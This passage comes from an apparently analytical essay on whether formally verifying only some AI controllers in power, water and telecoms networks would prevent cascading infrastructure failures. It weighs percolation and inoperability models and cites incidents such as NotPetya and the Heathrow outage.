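The study's finding applies to autonomous nodes, and a verified node is not necessarily autonomous. In the study, an autonomous communication server has its own power supply, and an autonomous power station has another way to communicate when its server fails. Proving that a server's software works correctly provides neither of these, so the finding does not show that verifying the most important 10 percent of AI systems would prevent most cascades.

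In the percolation model, two fully coupled random networks with four links per node collapse when about 39 percent of the nodes in one network fail at the start. Suppose engineers verify a random 10 percent of that network's nodes so well that they never fail at the start, but leave all their dependencies in place. Collapse then requires about 43 percent of the unverified nodes to fail. The improvement is small, and the collapse is still sudden, because a verified node stops working when its partner in the other network does.

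The result for autonomous nodes applies to AI only if verification comes with a fallback that removes the dependence. For a grid controller that runs in the cloud, the fallback could be a local controller, as long as the proof also covers that controller and the switch to it. A local controller without a proof could also make the node autonomous. Verification is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this kind of protection, but it makes the fallback more likely to work when needed.

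### The case for partial verification

Supporters can argue that verifying some systems leaves fewer places for a cascade to begin. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis took a version of this position by aiming guaranteed AI at safety-critical uses. The European incident data support this priority, since most reported cascades began in energy or telecoms and soon stopped. If that pattern holds, verifying only those two sectors could prevent many of the cascades that a universal requirement would, at much lower cost.

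Control failures can also do great damage even if they are a small share of all failures. Haimes and colleagues cite a 1999 pipeline rupture that leaked 277,000 gallons of petrol. They report that investigators blamed the computerised control system for responding slowly or not at all. A proof about response times might have helped if it had covered the computer's actual workload.

Work by Schneider and colleagues supports a second argument, that protecting a few hubs can benefit the whole network. They wrote about networks in general, not verified AI, so their result supports partial verification only where it comes with a fallback.

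Partial verification could also speed up recovery, because engineers restarting a system could reload an approved copy of its verified software, check the copy's digital fingerprint and rule out some causes of the failure. Ammann made society's resilience the goal of ARIA's programme in 2026, and Jackson argues that managing AI risk depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and on the systems around them.

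The dynamic version of the inoperability model shows how much faster recovery can matter. In the form that Clavijo Mesa and colleagues use, the loss at the next time step is:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + K[Ax(t) + c(t) − x(t)]

K contains each sector's recovery rate. Suppose an outage in the three-sector example begins with half the grid down and no other losses. The grid's recovery rate is 0.33 a day, which corresponds to a typical restoration time of 14 days. Over the whole outage, the grid loses the equivalent of 1.6 days of full output, and the water works loses about one day. Doubling the grid's recovery rate halves both losses.

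One weakness of this equation is that it uses the same rate for a sector's failure and recovery, whereas real systems can stop in minutes and take days to restart, as Heathrow did. But other research also finds large benefits from resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures. Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani (2026), in *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)*, modelled a company's infrastructure as 21 components with 33 dependencies and found that improving resilience reduced risk about twice as much as equivalent changes to the strength of the links or the importance of the components. The study covers only malicious cyber threats at one company, where one of the researchers works, so the factor of two may not apply elsewhere.

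### The case against

Critics of formal verification warn that it can create false confidence, a concern that applies strongly when only some systems are verified. Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system, which implies that a certificate for one controller can distract people from the interactions around it. Dickson warns that a proof may not describe the machine that operators actually run. Faraji and colleagues found a related problem in their case study, where assessing components separately hid some that became high-risk once dependencies were included.

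False confidence is especially dangerous when nothing looks wrong. Haimes and colleagues point out that an attack using false measurements is hard to detect if the numbers stay within their normal range. Staff who know that a controller is verified may be slower to question its decisions, even though the proof doesn't establish that the measurements are true. This is a good reason to publish a proof's assumptions along with its result, but not to prefer an unverified controller, which would receive the same false data.

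A second objection is that partial verification can move risk to neighbouring systems. In Brummitt and colleagues' sandpile model, the number of connections that best protects one network can increase the danger to another. Verified AI could similarly shift risk from the grid to water if its specification lets the grid disconnect districts that contain water pumps. Suppose these disconnections add 2 percentage points to water's own loss in the three-sector example. Grid loss still falls by 72 percent, from 2.8 to 0.8 percent, so the grid company could report a success, but water loss rises from 4.3 to 5.0 percent.

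To write a specification that prevents this, regulators would need information from outside the niche about which customers are essential and what happens when those customers lose power.

One objection to verifying only some systems is that the boundary will keep growing. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly argued in 2001 that nobody can properly understand one infrastructure in isolation from the others. If they are right, a regulator who starts by verifying the grid has no obvious place to stop. Jackson adds that organisations are exposed to accidents with other people's AI as well as their own, and compares such accidents to a campfire left burning in a dry forest.

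In the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, attackers compromised an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Faraji and colleagues describe how the attack then spread around the world within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk and caused more than $10 billion in damage. A regulator listing the systems critical to world shipping would probably not have included that software.

But the boundary does not have to expand along every link. Suppose a regulator wants water loss in the three-sector example to stay below 1 percent. Verifying the water works alone reduces it to 2.2 percent, and verifying the grid as well reduces it to 0.86 percent. Verifying the water works and installing generators at its pumps reduces it to 0.87 percent and leaves the grid outside the niche. The generators would need fuel and regular testing, but the water company could arrange both without asking the power company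 to prove anything.
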